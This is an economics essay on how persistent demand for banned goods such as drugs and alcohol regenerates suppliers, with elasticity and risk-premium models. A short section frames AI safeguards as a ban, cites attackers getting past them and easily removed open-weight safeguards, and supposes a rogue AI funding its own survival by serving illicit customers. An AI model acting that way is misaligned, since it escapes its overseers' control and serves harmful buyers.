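# Persistent Demand for Prohibited Goods and the Regrowth of Criminal Suppliers

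## What it means to say that demand regenerates criminal suppliers

An illegal market is a trade in goods or services that the law forbids, such as heroin or ivory. Governments mostly target supply by arresting and imprisoning dealers and seizing shipments. Economists and criminologists have argued for decades about whether this shrinks the trade, and much of their evidence comes from cocaine and heroin in the United States. They have repeatedly observed that customers tend to outlast sellers, so an arrest leaves behind buyers with money to spend, and someone else usually replaces the arrested seller.

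A fentanyl case in St. Louis followed this pattern. According to the prosecutors' account in the Riverfront Times, a local newspaper, undercover officers bought the drug for three months from November 2020 from a man who sold by phone. In February 2021 the police raided two addresses, jailed him and seized his phone, but the number kept working. Someone had moved it to another phone, which a 20-year-old was now using to sell. He sold to the officers four more times before they arrested him in May. Someone then moved the number again. When the officers called it, a stranger answered and sent them to an address where two more sellers met them.

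The first seller's phone and much of his stock were gone, but his phone number was still worth having, presumably because buyers still called it. However, the callers in the court papers were all police officers, and prosecutors eventually charged seven people. The case shows how fast a vacant selling position can fill, but not whether anyone in St. Louis used less fentanyl that spring.

### Market crimes and predatory crimes

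Jailing a burglar, by contrast, leaves no unmet demand among the householders he would have robbed. Department of Justice Canada's *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes* distinguishes predatory crimes, which move existing wealth from a victim to an offender by force or deception, from market-based crimes, which supply something new to a willing, paying buyer. When a dealer goes to prison, the buyer still has money to spend with another supplier.

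When police remove a supplier and a new or existing one takes over his customers, this is called replacement, and it affects how much crime a prison sentence prevents. Criminologists start by multiplying the crimes an offender commits each year by the years he spends in prison, so a two-year sentence for someone who commits 100 crimes a year would prevent 200. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001), a review by an expert committee, accepts this calculation for a serial rapist, because nobody steps in to commit his crimes while he is away. For a drug dealer, the estimate may be far too high, since other sellers can make his sales.

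Predatory and market crimes can overlap. A burglar who steals to sell needs a fence, a dealer in stolen goods, and the Canadian typology counts the theft as predatory and the resale as a market crime. If the burglar is locked up, the fence still wants stock. Unmet demand is easiest to see in drug selling, but the National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) mentions a similar argument that market mechanisms may bring replacements into other types of crime too.

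### Supply, demand and competition

Demand is the amount buyers want at each price, and supply is the amount sellers will offer at each price. A market settles at the price where the two match. If selling becomes more costly or dangerous, sellers offer less at each price, so the price rises and people buy less.

How much less people buy when the price rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 percent. It is normally negative. Suppose users in a neighbourhood buy 1,000 doses a week at $10 each, spending $10,000, and policing pushes the price up by 20 percent, to $12. With an elasticity of −0.5, purchases fall by 10 percent to 900 doses, and spending rises to $10,800. With an elasticity of −1.5, purchases fall by 30 percent to 700 doses, and spending drops to $8,400. Economists call demand inelastic when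 the elasticity lies between 0 and −1, where a higher price raises total spending even though people buy less.

In a competitive market, no seller controls the price. A seller who charges far above cost loses customers to a rival who charges a little less, so the price stays close to the cost of supplying the good, including compensation for the danger. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, recall that describing drug markets as competitive was controversial in the 1980s; most researchers now accept the description. When police arrest a dealer in a market with many sellers, someone who can serve that dealer's customers is usually already at work.

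### The argument in four steps

In its shortest form the argument runs: demand persists, the ban raises the price, the price attracts suppliers, and arrests create openings for them.

Demand persists because arresting a seller does not directly reduce anyone's wish to buy. Some bans do not target buyers at all. American Prohibition, for example, outlawed the sale of alcohol, but most states allowed people to keep it at home. However, the National Research Council lists the belief that drug users will pay anything as a common error, and notes that high prices and inconvenience may keep some people from starting and push some tired long-term users to stop. Demand can still regenerate suppliers if enough buyers remain at the higher price to make selling worthwhile.

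The price rises because illegality makes selling expensive. A dealer cannot call the police after a robbery or sue a customer who fails to pay. He has to spend time hiding his stock and choosing his meetings carefully, and he wants compensation for the risk of being imprisoned or shot. Some of these costs would exist even if the police did nothing, since other criminals can rob a dealer knowing that he will not report it.

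The high price then draws people into the trade. In their study of a drug-selling gang, which the National Research Council cites, the economists Levitt and Venkatesh quote a member who left a fast-food job when his drug income rose and went back when it fell. Not everyone moves so easily between legal and illegal work, and the Council found the evidence on this incomplete and conflicting. Part of the high price only compensates sellers for risk. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, show that in a competitive trade a harsher penalty raises the price just enough to cover the added risk, so expected profit, averaged over sellers who are caught and those who aren't, stays the same. The price therefore keeps attracting enough sellers to serve the remaining buyers.

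When demand is inelastic, buyers spend more in total as tighter enforcement raises prices. Becker and colleagues conclude that more resources then flow into the drug business even while consumption falls. According to a summary of their research by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the higher prices help pay for the traffickers' side of the drug war.

Finally, arrests create openings. An ethnographer described to the National Research Council a New York crack crew in which two cousins employed twelve sellers. Each seller kept 20 percent of his sales of $5 vials. Many worked only part-time at legal jobs and wanted more hours selling, so when the police arrested one seller, some of the other eleven took over his shifts. When the police arrested a boss, some of his sellers looked for places in other local crews, preferably ones whose bosses and customers they already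 knew, and the trade recovered less completely, at least at first. The National Research Council's 2014 review retells a case from Milwaukee in the mid-1990s, where the police made 94 drug arrests within three months at a single street corner and the market there continued to thrive.

None of the four steps is certain to happen. Caulkins and Reuter (2016), in *Reorienting the Criminal Justice System to Deal with Illegal Drugs More Effectively and Humanely*, compare two synthetic drugs. The American LSD market never truly recovered after the arrest of one major producer in 2001, while the methamphetamine market has recovered repeatedly after governments cut off its chemical ingredients and police closed its laboratories. They think this is probably because LSD is much harder to make. People still wanted LSD, and presumably others would have liked to sell it to them, but few could replace the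 arrested producer.

### A weaker and a stronger claim

People draw two conclusions from this argument, often together. The weaker claim is that enforcement cannot eliminate the market, and the stronger is that enforcement has no lasting effect on the market's size. Suppose 1,000 people would buy a drug if it were legal, 300 buy it under a ban, and every dealer the police arrest is replaced within a week. The weaker claim is true of this market, but the stronger one is badly wrong because the ban has cut the number of buyers by 70 percent.

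The weaker claim follows fairly directly from the four steps. As a drug's price rises, the users who care least about it tend to quit first. The remaining customers are those willing to pay the most, so the reward for supplying them grows as the market shrinks. The claim might not hold for a good that only a handful of people can produce, but it is hard to find anyone who disputes it for cocaine or heroin.

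Drug Policy Alliance's *Rethinking the Drug Dealer Executive Summary* (2023) makes the stronger claim that imprisoning sellers does not reduce supply, raise prices or prevent drug use, because new recruits or remaining sellers inevitably replace a prisoner as long as demand is unaffected. It cites the drug policy scholar Mark Kleiman, who observed that the number of Americans behind bars for drug dealing rose from about 15,000 in 1980 to about 450,000 while the prices of all major drugs fell dramatically. Caulkins and Reuter's essay on prices raises a similar puzzle, since a cocaine seller's risk of prison was plausibly more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet cocaine's price was only a quarter as high.

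Those figures count against the view that arrests alone set the price, but they do not show what the price would have been with fewer arrests. Kuziemko and Levitt's *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders* estimates that the tougher punishment introduced since 1985 left cocaine prices 10 to 15 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and consumption as much as 20 percent lower. The consumption estimate assumes that buyers respond strongly to price. With an elasticity of −0.5, the same price rise would cut consumption by only 5 to 7.5 percent. On either estimate, the reduction in consumption was small compared with the thirtyfold rise in imprisonment.

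The disagreement arises partly because "enforcement" can mean either a ban with basic policing or more police and longer sentences added to an existing ban. Caulkins and Reuter argue that prohibition makes hard drugs much more expensive than they would be if legal, and so holds down use. But in the established American markets for cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, they see little evidence or theory to suggest that more pressure on sellers reduces use. When the police break up a network that sold 100 kilograms a year, consumption in the following year rarely falls by as much as 100 kilograms. In an earlier essay, they add that enforcement probably does more to stop a mass market from forming than to shrink one that has formed, though they concede that this is hard to test because a market that never formed leaves little to measure.

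Enforcement could have a lasting effect on a market even if the effect of each arrest is temporary. Suppose that every arrested dealer is replaced after a month. A steady stream of arrests could still keep the market permanently below the size it would otherwise reach. The National Research Council therefore considers the key question to be whether enforcement removes people faster than the market adapts. Its committee found economic theory clear that enforcement reduces supply, but the size of the effect unknown. It was also unconvinced by officials who cite drug seizures as proof of success, since traffickers may simply send another shipment.

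The evidence supports the weaker claim for established drug markets, but not the stronger claim as a general rule. It does support a narrower version of the stronger claim, that arresting more sellers achieves very little where a mass market already exists and sellers are easy to replace.

### Why the question arises for AI services

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or code, or to carry out tasks on a computer. Companies that offer these models add safeguards, which are the training, filters and account rules that make an AI service refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers now use several layers of safeguards, and reports tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can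 download and run on their own machines. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), releasing these files is irreversible and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside the control of its developer, any lawful operator or a state. The question about drug dealers also applies to AI because safeguards, like a ban, withhold something that some people want, for lawful or criminal purposes, and others can profit by supplying it. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools for attacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). If the police or a company shut down one such seller, its customers can look for another. A rogue AI that could serve those customers might, in principle, use their payments to keep itself running.

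### Who has to judge, and in what order

Police commanders face this question when they choose between arresting many street sellers and pursuing a few suppliers with rare skills or contacts. Legislators face it when they set penalties, or decide whether to ban a product or to tax and regulate it. AI companies face it when they close a customer's account, and more sharply when they consider releasing a model's files, because they cannot undo the release.

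Authorities trying to suppress an illegal market first need to know how much less people will buy if the product becomes more expensive or harder to find. Without that estimate, they can't tell whether a price rise will reduce sellers' income or increase it. They then need to know how much illegality adds to the price and how much of that increase only compensates sellers for risk, as well as who could replace a supplier they remove, and how quickly. They can sensibly choose a measure only after answering these questions, since the best target is whatever would be hardest for the trade to replace, which is sometimes the demand itself. After acting, they must check whether the whole market shrank or the same trade moved to another place, platform or product. For a rogue AI, they must also ask whether income from customers would cover the cost of keeping the system running with no person in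 charge of it, a question that never arose with drug markets.

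## Estimating how buyers respond to a higher price

The full price of a banned good is the money price plus the buyer's search time, risk of fraud and risk of punishment. A heroin buyer, for example, may spend an hour finding a dealer, the bag may turn out to be mostly filler, and the police may stop him on the way home.

Researchers usually observe only the money price, which can lead them to underestimate how sensitive buyers are to the full price, including the trouble and risk of buying. Suppose a dose costs $10 and the buyer considers the trouble and risk equivalent to paying another $10, so the full price is $20. If the money price doubles, the full price rises by only half, to $30. Buyers who would halve their purchases if the full price doubled would then cut them by about a third. An analyst who sees only the money price would attribute that smaller cut to a doubling in price.

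The police can also raise the full price without changing the money price, for example by arresting buyers or driving dealers to places that are hard to find. People then buy less without paying more per dose, so sellers' income falls. There is some evidence that buyers respond to these measures. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier review of marijuana research, by Pacula and Lundberg, which concluded that users respond to legal risk as well as to the money price.

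### What a doubled price does to spending

An elasticity describes the effect of a small price change and can't simply be multiplied by a large one. With an elasticity of −1.5, that would imply that a 100 percent price rise cuts purchases by 150 percent, which is impossible. For large changes, economists often assume that the elasticity is constant, so each further 1 percent increase in price cuts remaining purchases by the same percentage. Doubling the price then multiplies the quantity bought by 2^ε, where ε is the elasticity, and total spending by 2^(1+ε).

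| Elasticity | Quantity after the price doubles | Spending after the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 80% | 159% |
| −0.5 | 71% | 141% |
| −0.9 | 54% | 107% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% |
| −1.5 | 35% | 71% |

Suppose buyers spend $10,000 a week on 1,000 doses and the price doubles. With an elasticity of −0.5, they would buy about 707 doses for $14,100. With an elasticity of −1.5, they would buy about 354 doses for $7,100. This spending affects more than the sellers' income. Caulkins and Reuter (1996) point out in *The Meaning and Utility of Drug Prices* that many of the harms of drugs relate to what users spend, as when a user steals to pay for heroin.

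Buyers' elasticity is probably not constant. As the price rises, they run short of money and demand becomes more elastic. Surveys that ask cannabis users how much they would buy at a series of prices show this pattern. In one by Amlung and MacKillop, which *Characteristics that influence purchase choice for cannabis products* summarises, demand for illegal cannabis became elastic at about $14 a gram. A price increase would raise users' spending below that price and reduce it above. An elasticity measured at today's price may therefore be a poor guide to how buyers would respond if the price doubled.

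### Why prices and quantities are hard to observe

Dealers often dilute a drug while keeping its street price the same. If a $100 gram goes from 50 percent pure to 25 percent, the buyer pays $400 for each pure gram instead of $200, an increase that the street price doesn't show. When purity improves, a rise in the street price overstates any rise in the price of a pure gram. Thompson and Koichi, in a study that Payne and colleagues include, found that Americans bought more methamphetamine as its price rose, with an elasticity of +0.51. They had not adjusted the price for purity, and suspected that the drug had improved. Adjusting for purity does not fully solve the problem, because buyers often don't know how pure a drug is when they buy it and can respond only to the quality they expect.

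Even the money price can be unclear. In Luxembourg's drug consumption rooms, where people can use drugs they have bought elsewhere, some clients reported a price per gram and others a price per sample. *Consumer expectations, drug effects, price and purity of heroin and cocaine* converts the sample prices by assuming a typical weight of 311 milligrams. Excluding the cheapest 10% and the most expensive 10% of the resulting prices, heroin still ranged from about €21 to €64 a gram.

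Data on the quantities people buy are worse than data on prices. Household surveys reach few people who are homeless or in jail, and those who do answer may hide their drug use. Missing the heaviest users distorts the estimates most, because they buy so much. Payne and colleagues cite a 2001 American survey in which regular or heavy users accounted for 71 percent of all drug purchases. Many surveys also ask only whether a person used a drug in the past month or year, so they don't detect when someone goes from four doses a day to two.

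Even perfect records of prices and quantities would not be enough on their own to estimate the elasticity, because either supply or demand may have shifted between records. If a drug becomes fashionable, for example, its price and sales can rise together, which could be misread as evidence that high prices attract buyers. Researchers therefore look for price changes caused by changes in supply, such as a border closure, or set the prices themselves in an experiment.

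The two approaches can give very different results, even for the same people. When Saudi Arabia tightened its border with Yemen, the price of khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, rose in the Jazan region. *Impact of khat price increases on consumption behavior* reports that users bought less but their average spending nearly doubled, which suggests inelastic demand. The researchers then asked the users how they would react to further increases of 10 to 50 percent. Their answers implied an elasticity of −2.38, at which spending would fall sharply. Perhaps the users had already reached the limit of what they could afford, or perhaps they overestimated how much they would cut down.

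### What the studies of illegal drugs find

Becker, Murphy and Grossman, whose model of illegal markets appeared above, use an elasticity of about −0.5, which they describe as the central tendency of the estimates available in 2006. But they warn that no reliable estimates exist, mainly because data on prices and quantities are scarce.

Two later reviews produced estimates on either side of that figure. Gallet (2014) pooled 462 estimates from 42 studies and arrived at −0.33. Payne and colleagues updated this work with studies from 2010 to 2019. They took each study's median estimate for each drug, which gave 44 figures from 35 studies, and the average was about −0.9. The averages were −0.94 for heroin, −0.84 for cocaine, −0.79 for marijuana and −1.08 for methamphetamine and other amphetamines.

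Most of the gap between the reviews comes from what they measure. About half of Gallet's studies measured participation, meaning whether a person uses a drug at all, which usually responds less to price than the amount users consume does. Payne and colleagues left participation out because it doesn't capture how regular and heavy users adjust. But total consumption depends on both the number of users and how much each consumes. If a 10 percent price rise leads 3 percent of users to quit and the rest to cut back by 5 percent, consumption falls by about 8 percent, provided that those who quit had used an average amount. Taken at face value, an elasticity of −0.9 among continuing users would make total demand elastic if even a modest share of users also quit.

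The −0.9 figure may be misleading because it is a simple average, which gives a small experiment as much weight as a large survey. The ten figures that the review labels experimental average about −1.4, while the other 34 average about −0.76. Several of the heroin figures are for opium in colonial Asia, including −0.85 for the Dutch East Indies between 1923 and 1938 and −0.22 for Java between 1875 and 1904. The average for heroin is −0.79 in the United States and −1.92 in Australia, but the Australian figure comes from two experimental studies.

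Some individual studies deserve more weight. Olmstead and colleagues recorded the daily purchases of 120 regular heroin users in the United States and compared what each person bought at higher and lower prices. They also ran an experiment in which they varied the price. Both methods gave a price elasticity of −0.8, so at least here the experiment did not exaggerate buyers' response. An older study, *The Demand for Illicit Drugs*, linked prices from the Drug Enforcement Administration to survey answers from 49,802 people. It found a participation elasticity for heroin of −0.80 to −0.90, far larger than it would be if addicts paid any price.

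A price elasticity of −0.5 to −1 seems reasonable for the established drugs, though the evidence does not exclude values outside that range. Within it, doubling the price would cut consumption by 29 to 50 percent. The effect on sellers' income is much less certain, ranging from no change to a substantial increase.

### Addiction, habit and time

The average elasticities don't fit the idea that addiction makes demand fixed, which would put heroin and cocaine near zero and give marijuana a much larger elasticity. Gallet suggests this is because users of hard drugs have more experience of the market and know more about prices and substitutes. Limited income is probably another reason. If the price of heroin doubles, someone who already spends nearly all his income on it has to halve his purchases unless he finds more money. That is an elasticity of −1, however strong his craving.

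The evidence on heavy users is thin and contradictory. In a French sample of 250 people who used cannabis almost daily, the short-run elasticity was between −1.7 and −2.1. An American study of frequent users found an elasticity of about −0.04, with hardly any difference between users with and without symptoms of dependence. These estimates are unlikely to both hold for heavy users in general.

Demand usually becomes more elastic with time. Gallet finds this for illegal drugs, as do Payne and colleagues. People need time to notice a price change and act on it. With an addictive good, using less this year also weakens the habit that would have driven use next year. The theory of rational addiction, in which users consider the future effects of their habit, therefore predicts a larger response in the long run. Becker and colleagues note that only a few drug studies had used that theory, so many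 published estimates may understate the response to a permanent price rise.

The difference between short-run and long-run elasticity can reverse the effect of a higher price on sellers' income. Suppose the elasticity is −0.6 in the first year, and the following years add −0.3, −0.15 and so on, so that it approaches −1.2. If the price doubles and stays there, consumption falls to 66 percent of its old level in the first year, 54 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third. Spending rises to 132 percent of its old level in the first year, falls to 107 percent in the second, and is slightly below where it started by the third. A crackdown that raises prices for only a few months would increase spending but produce little of the later decline. Nobody has established whether long-run demand for heroin or cocaine is this elastic.

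### Demand for one seller's product

A buyer who would hardly cut his drug use when all prices rise may still leave a particular dealer over a small price difference. Suppose that market demand has an elasticity of −0.5. If every dealer raises his price by 20 percent, each loses about 10 percent of his sales. If only one dealer does so and half his customers switch to other dealers without cutting their consumption, his sales fall by 50 percent, an elasticity of −2.5.

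An analyst who studies a single dealer, website, brand or grade of drug can mistake buyers who switch to another for buyers who quit. In one experiment on marijuana, the price elasticity of demand was −1.97 for the low grade and −1.11 for the higher one. When Amlung and MacKillop offered cannabis users a legal alternative, the price at which demand for illegal cannabis turned elastic fell from about $14 a gram to about $8.

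Buyers tend to respond less to a higher price when they have no cheaper alternative. In Brazil, *Effects of the illicit market on the price elasticity of cigarette consumption* estimates an elasticity of −0.90 for legal cigarettes among the poorest quarter of smokers, but only −0.31 for illegal ones. Presumably smokers can switch to smuggled cigarettes when legal ones become more expensive, while those who already smoke smuggled cigarettes have fewer options.

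A monopolist faces the demand of the whole market. If its elasticity were −0.5, he could raise his price, sell less and take in more money, so he would keep raising the price until demand turned elastic. Becker and colleagues therefore regard a market elasticity near −0.5 as evidence against a single cartel controlling supply.

### Drinking under American Prohibition

The United States banned the production and sale of alcohol nationally from 1920 to 1933. Prohibition ought to be the best large test of how a ban affects consumption, but nobody recorded bootleggers' sales. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, therefore estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They concluded that it fell at the start of Prohibition to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Consumption was almost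 the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

Each of these proxies has faults. Heavy drinking causes most cirrhosis, a fatal scarring of the liver, but this can take many years. The death rate can fall quickly when people stop drinking but rise slowly when they start again. Arrests for drunkenness respond faster, but they depend on the police, who might have arrested more people to support the ban or fewer to make it look successful.

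A more serious problem is that many writers compared cirrhosis deaths in years such as 1915 and 1925 and credited Prohibition with the fall of almost 50 percent. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, show that the death rate began to decline in 1908 and had nearly reached its 1920 level by 1919, before the national ban. After allowing for other influences, they estimate that the ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10 to 20 percent. Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, studied drunkenness arrests in up to 599 cities and found that the ban reduced arrests by 20 to 30 percent in 1920–22 but had roughly no effect in 1923–25.

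Those estimates may be too low. Arrests in 1923–25 were still 36 to 52 percent below their average before 1918, but the statistical model explains the difference by other factors, including the federal tax on spirits. Bootleggers did not pay that tax, so if part of the decline during the ban is assigned to it, the estimate of the ban's effect is too low. The ban also covered the whole country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected cities for comparison. For the earlier state bans, Dills and Miron found a minimal effect on cirrhosis. But Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, corrected the dates on which those bans took effect, allowed for counties that were already dry, and found significantly fewer deaths.

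Sales records from after repeal also suggest a larger effect. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, report that apparent consumption per person was 37 percent of its 1910 peak in 1934 and still 58 percent in 1939. The Depression must explain some of the decline, although cigarette smoking, which was legal throughout, fell by only about 15 percent between 1929 and 1933. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that the ban changed drinking habits for long after repeal. But official figures for 1934 would miss any bootleg liquor people still drank, and comparing with a peak year exaggerates the decline.

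Estimating an elasticity from these figures requires knowing how much prices rose, which is disputed. Jacks and colleagues cite estimates that alcohol cost at least five times as much under Prohibition. If prices rose fivefold and drinking settled at 65 percent of its old level, the elasticity would be ln 0.65 ÷ ln 5, or about −0.27, and spending would have more than tripled. But *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron 1999) finds some support for the possibility that prices did not rise substantially. If they rose by only half, the same fall in drinking would imply an elasticity of about −1.06, with spending almost unchanged. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Americans spent more on alcohol during Prohibition than before, which would be consistent with inelastic demand but isn't enough to estimate the elasticity.

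Both calculations also assume that price was the only thing that changed. Some people stopped drinking because they respected the law or had come to disapprove of alcohol, and would have stopped at any price. Prohibition is reasonable evidence that a ban can reduce consumption without ending it, but it is a poor basis for estimating a price elasticity.

### When demand falls without the help of enforcement

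Boston University's *POV*, a commentary on the centenary of Prohibition, links changes in drinking in the early 1920s to a severe recession. People had less money in 1920 and 1921 and drank less, then drank more once the economy recovered. An official who looked only at those first two years could have credited the police with a decline that was partly due to unemployment.

Price helps to show whether a drop in drug purchases came from reduced supply or reduced demand. When enforcement makes a drug harder to supply, people buy less and the price rises. When buyers lose interest or income, they also buy less, but the price stays the same or falls. Analysts need to adjust the price for purity before making this comparison, and they should check whether purchases began to fall before the measure that supposedly caused the decline.

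American fentanyl deaths show how hard it is in practice to estimate how buyers respond to a higher price. Deaths peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. In November 2026 the White House celebrated the decline by pointing to successes since President Trump took office in January 2025. Mann (2026) reports in *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* that most of the progress had come earlier, under President Biden. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, date the start of the decline to mid-2023.

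Even with the correct date, the cause remains uncertain. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science in January 2026, combines US and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions and argues that there was a major supply disruption. According to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026), the likely source was tighter Chinese control of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, rather than American policing or treatment. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions a rival explanation, that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Those deaths would have reduced demand.

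Both the availability and the potency of fentanyl declined. The drop in potency gives some reason to prefer the supply explanation, because dealers who had merely lost customers would have had no obvious reason to sell a weaker product. Unless the street price fell as much as potency did, buyers were paying more for each unit of the pure drug. Deaths are not a reliable measure of how much less they bought, because a user who takes the same number of weaker doses is less likely to die.

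## Calculating what illegality adds to prices and profits

A gram of cocaine that sells for over $100 in Chicago leaves Colombia at a cost of barely $1, according to Caulkins and Reuter. Most of the difference is probably cost rather than profit, since sellers have to hide from the police, replace the stock they lose and live with the risk of prison and violence. The relative size of these costs determines how much a tougher penalty will raise the price and whether sellers end up better off.

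### The price in a competitive illegal market

Becker and colleagues start by assuming a competitive market in which each unit costs the same to supply, however many are delivered. The price then equals that cost, which for an illegal good includes the cost of units that never reach a buyer.

Suppose a smuggler spends c on a unit, which is what it would cost to supply in a legal market, and another A on avoiding detection. With probability p the police catch him. They confiscate the unit and impose a punishment that he considers as bad as losing a sum of money, F. For each unit he sends, he therefore expects to bear a cost of c + A + pF, but he sells only a share 1 − p of his units. Dividing the cost by that share gives the price at which he breaks even on average:

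P = (c + A + pF) ÷ (1 − p)

The formula becomes simpler with the odds of capture, θ = p ÷ (1 − p), in place of the probability. The odds are the number of units lost for each unit sold. If the police catch one smuggler in five, they catch one for every four who get through, so θ is 0.25. The price is then

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

The price exceeds the legal cost c by three amounts. The first is A, which includes bribes and hiding places. Becker and colleagues also count the cost of doing business without courts to enforce contracts, and of using clumsier production and transport methods that the police are less likely to notice. The second is θ(c + A), the cost of replacing confiscated units. The third is θF, which compensates sellers for the risk of punishment. The second and third together are the risk premium in this model.

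Suppose a good has a legal cost of $10 a unit, and sellers spend another $20 a unit to avoid detection. The police catch one unit in five, and the punishment is equivalent to losing $100. The price is $30 × 1.25 + 0.25 × $100, or $62.50. To check this, suppose five smugglers send one unit each. They spend $150 between them, and one suffers a punishment equivalent to $100, for a total cost of $250. The other four sell their units for $62.50 each, which also comes to $250.

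Now suppose that legislators double the penalty and sellers go on spending $20 on avoiding detection.

| Per unit | F = $100 | F = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cost, c | $10 | $10 |
| Avoiding detection, A | $20 | $20 |
| Replacing confiscated units, θ(c + A) | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Compensation for punishment, θF | $25 | $50 |
| Price | $62.50 | $87.50 |
| Gain of a seller who escapes capture | $32.50 | $57.50 |
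| Loss of a seller whom the police catch | $130 | $230 |
| Expected profit | $0 | $0 |

When the penalty doubles, the price rises by only 40 percent because punishment accounts for only part of the price. With a price elasticity of −0.5, buyers then purchase about 15 percent less but spend about 18 percent more. Buyers who had been purchasing 1,000 units a week would now purchase 845, and their weekly spending would rise from $62,500 to about $73,950.

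Raising the odds of capture increases the price slightly more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, because the police confiscate more goods when they catch more sellers. In the original example, a 10 percent increase in the odds of capture raises the price by 5.2 percent, while a 10 percent increase in the penalty raises it by 4 percent.

Sellers would probably respond to a harsher penalty by taking more care. Suppose they could halve the chance of capture, to 10 percent, by spending $40 on avoidance instead of $20. At the original penalty, the extra spending would raise the break-even price from $62.50 to $66.70, so it would not be worthwhile. At the doubled penalty, it would lower the break-even price from $87.50 to $77.80, and competition would push the market price down to that level. Holding A fixed therefore exaggerates how far a tougher penalty raises the price.

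### Whether prohibition makes sellers richer

In the example, expected profit is zero before and after the penalty doubles, whatever the elasticity of demand, so the common claim that prohibition raises drug dealers' profits does not hold there. Revenue does rise, because demand is inelastic. With an elasticity of −1.5, it would have fallen by about 15 percent.

Realised profit is what one seller ends up with, and it can be large. A smuggler who escapes capture has paid $30 for his goods and precautions and keeps the whole risk premium, which rises from $32.50 to $57.50 a unit when the penalty doubles. If the police catch him, he loses the $30 and is punished as well. Under the doubled penalty, this loss totals $230, which four gains of $57.50 exactly offset.

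Caulkins and Reuter give an example with larger sums. Suppose certain dealers face a 50 percent chance of a prison term that none of them would serve for less than $500,000. Each dealer will demand an extra $250,000 to take the risk. Half of them then make $250,000 without going to prison, and the other half serve the term for far less than they would have accepted. Young people in the neighbourhood see the dealers who got rich but not the ones in prison.

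Becker and colleagues conclude that harsher punishment increases the realised profits of sellers who escape it. This is true if sellers keep their precautions unchanged, but not always if they adjust them. Each extra dollar of penalty raises the price by θ dollars, or 25 cents in the original example. If sellers respond by increasing their spending on avoidance by more than that, the margin of those who escape shrinks. When sellers double this spending to $40, the margin falls from $32.50 a unit under the lighter penalty to $27.80.

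"Profit" can also be confusing because accountants would not count a prison sentence as a business expense. In *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, Caulkins and MacCoun (2003) define a dealer's economic return as his revenue minus the cost of the drugs, his ordinary business costs and the value he places on risks such as prison and injury. His accounting profit leaves out those risks. In the example, sellers as a group take in $62,500 a week and spend $37,500 on goods and avoidance, which leaves $25,000 in cash. If the punishment is prison instead of a fine, they keep that cash, and doubling the penalty raises it to about $42,300. Their economic return is still zero because the extra money only compensates them for the more severe punishment.

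So prohibition may bring dealers more cash without making dealing a better career. The cash still matters. Becker and colleagues argue that the huge profits of traffickers who avoid detection give them the means to corrupt officials and a reason to kill police officers and competitors.

### When expected profits do rise

Expected profit stays at zero only while people with the same costs as existing sellers can join the trade. A seller with an advantage that newcomers can't copy has a positive expected profit, which a tougher penalty can even increase.

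Suppose one smuggler has a better route at no extra expense, and the police catch him only 10 percent of the time. Ordinary smugglers still set the price at $62.50. For each unit he sends, he expects $56.25 from sales, spends $30 and bears an expected punishment of $10, which leaves $16.25. If the penalty doubles for everyone and the price rises to $87.50, he expects to make $28.75 per unit. His profit grows because the heavier penalty adds less to his expected costs than to his competitors', while the price rises equally for all of them.

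Tolerance of risk works in a similar way. A smuggler who minds prison half as much as the others expects to make, by his own valuation, $10 a unit at the original penalty and $20 at the doubled one. Either advantage lasts only while it is rare. If plenty of people minded prison as little, they would enter the trade and undercut one another until the price just compensated them.

A ban tends to change who supplies the good. When American Prohibition began, most legal producers of alcohol left the business. According to Becker and colleagues, the firms that took over were more willing to supply illegal retailers and more skilled at evading or bribing the police and courts. They presumably had higher production costs than the producers they replaced, or they would already have dominated the legal trade.

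Barriers to entry can also raise expected profits. *The US Drug War Started 47 Years Ago* (2018), a commentary from the American free-market foundation FEE, quotes a 1991 television interview in which the economist Milton Friedman said that "the role of the government is to protect the drug cartel". He reasoned that border patrols made smuggling so expensive that only organisations like the Medellín cartel, with their fleets of aircraft, could survive. In his view, enforcement gave these organisations the advantages of a monopolist by keeping out smaller rivals and keeping the price high.

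But expensive aircraft don't guarantee a profit beyond what covers their cost and the risk. If several large organisations compete for the same customers, they have to cut their prices. Caulkins and Reuter describe cocaine smuggling as a competitive service and attribute its high price to risk, not monopoly. The inelastic demand for established drugs is also evidence against a single cartel. Friedman's argument seems more plausible for a drug such as LSD, which few people know how to make.

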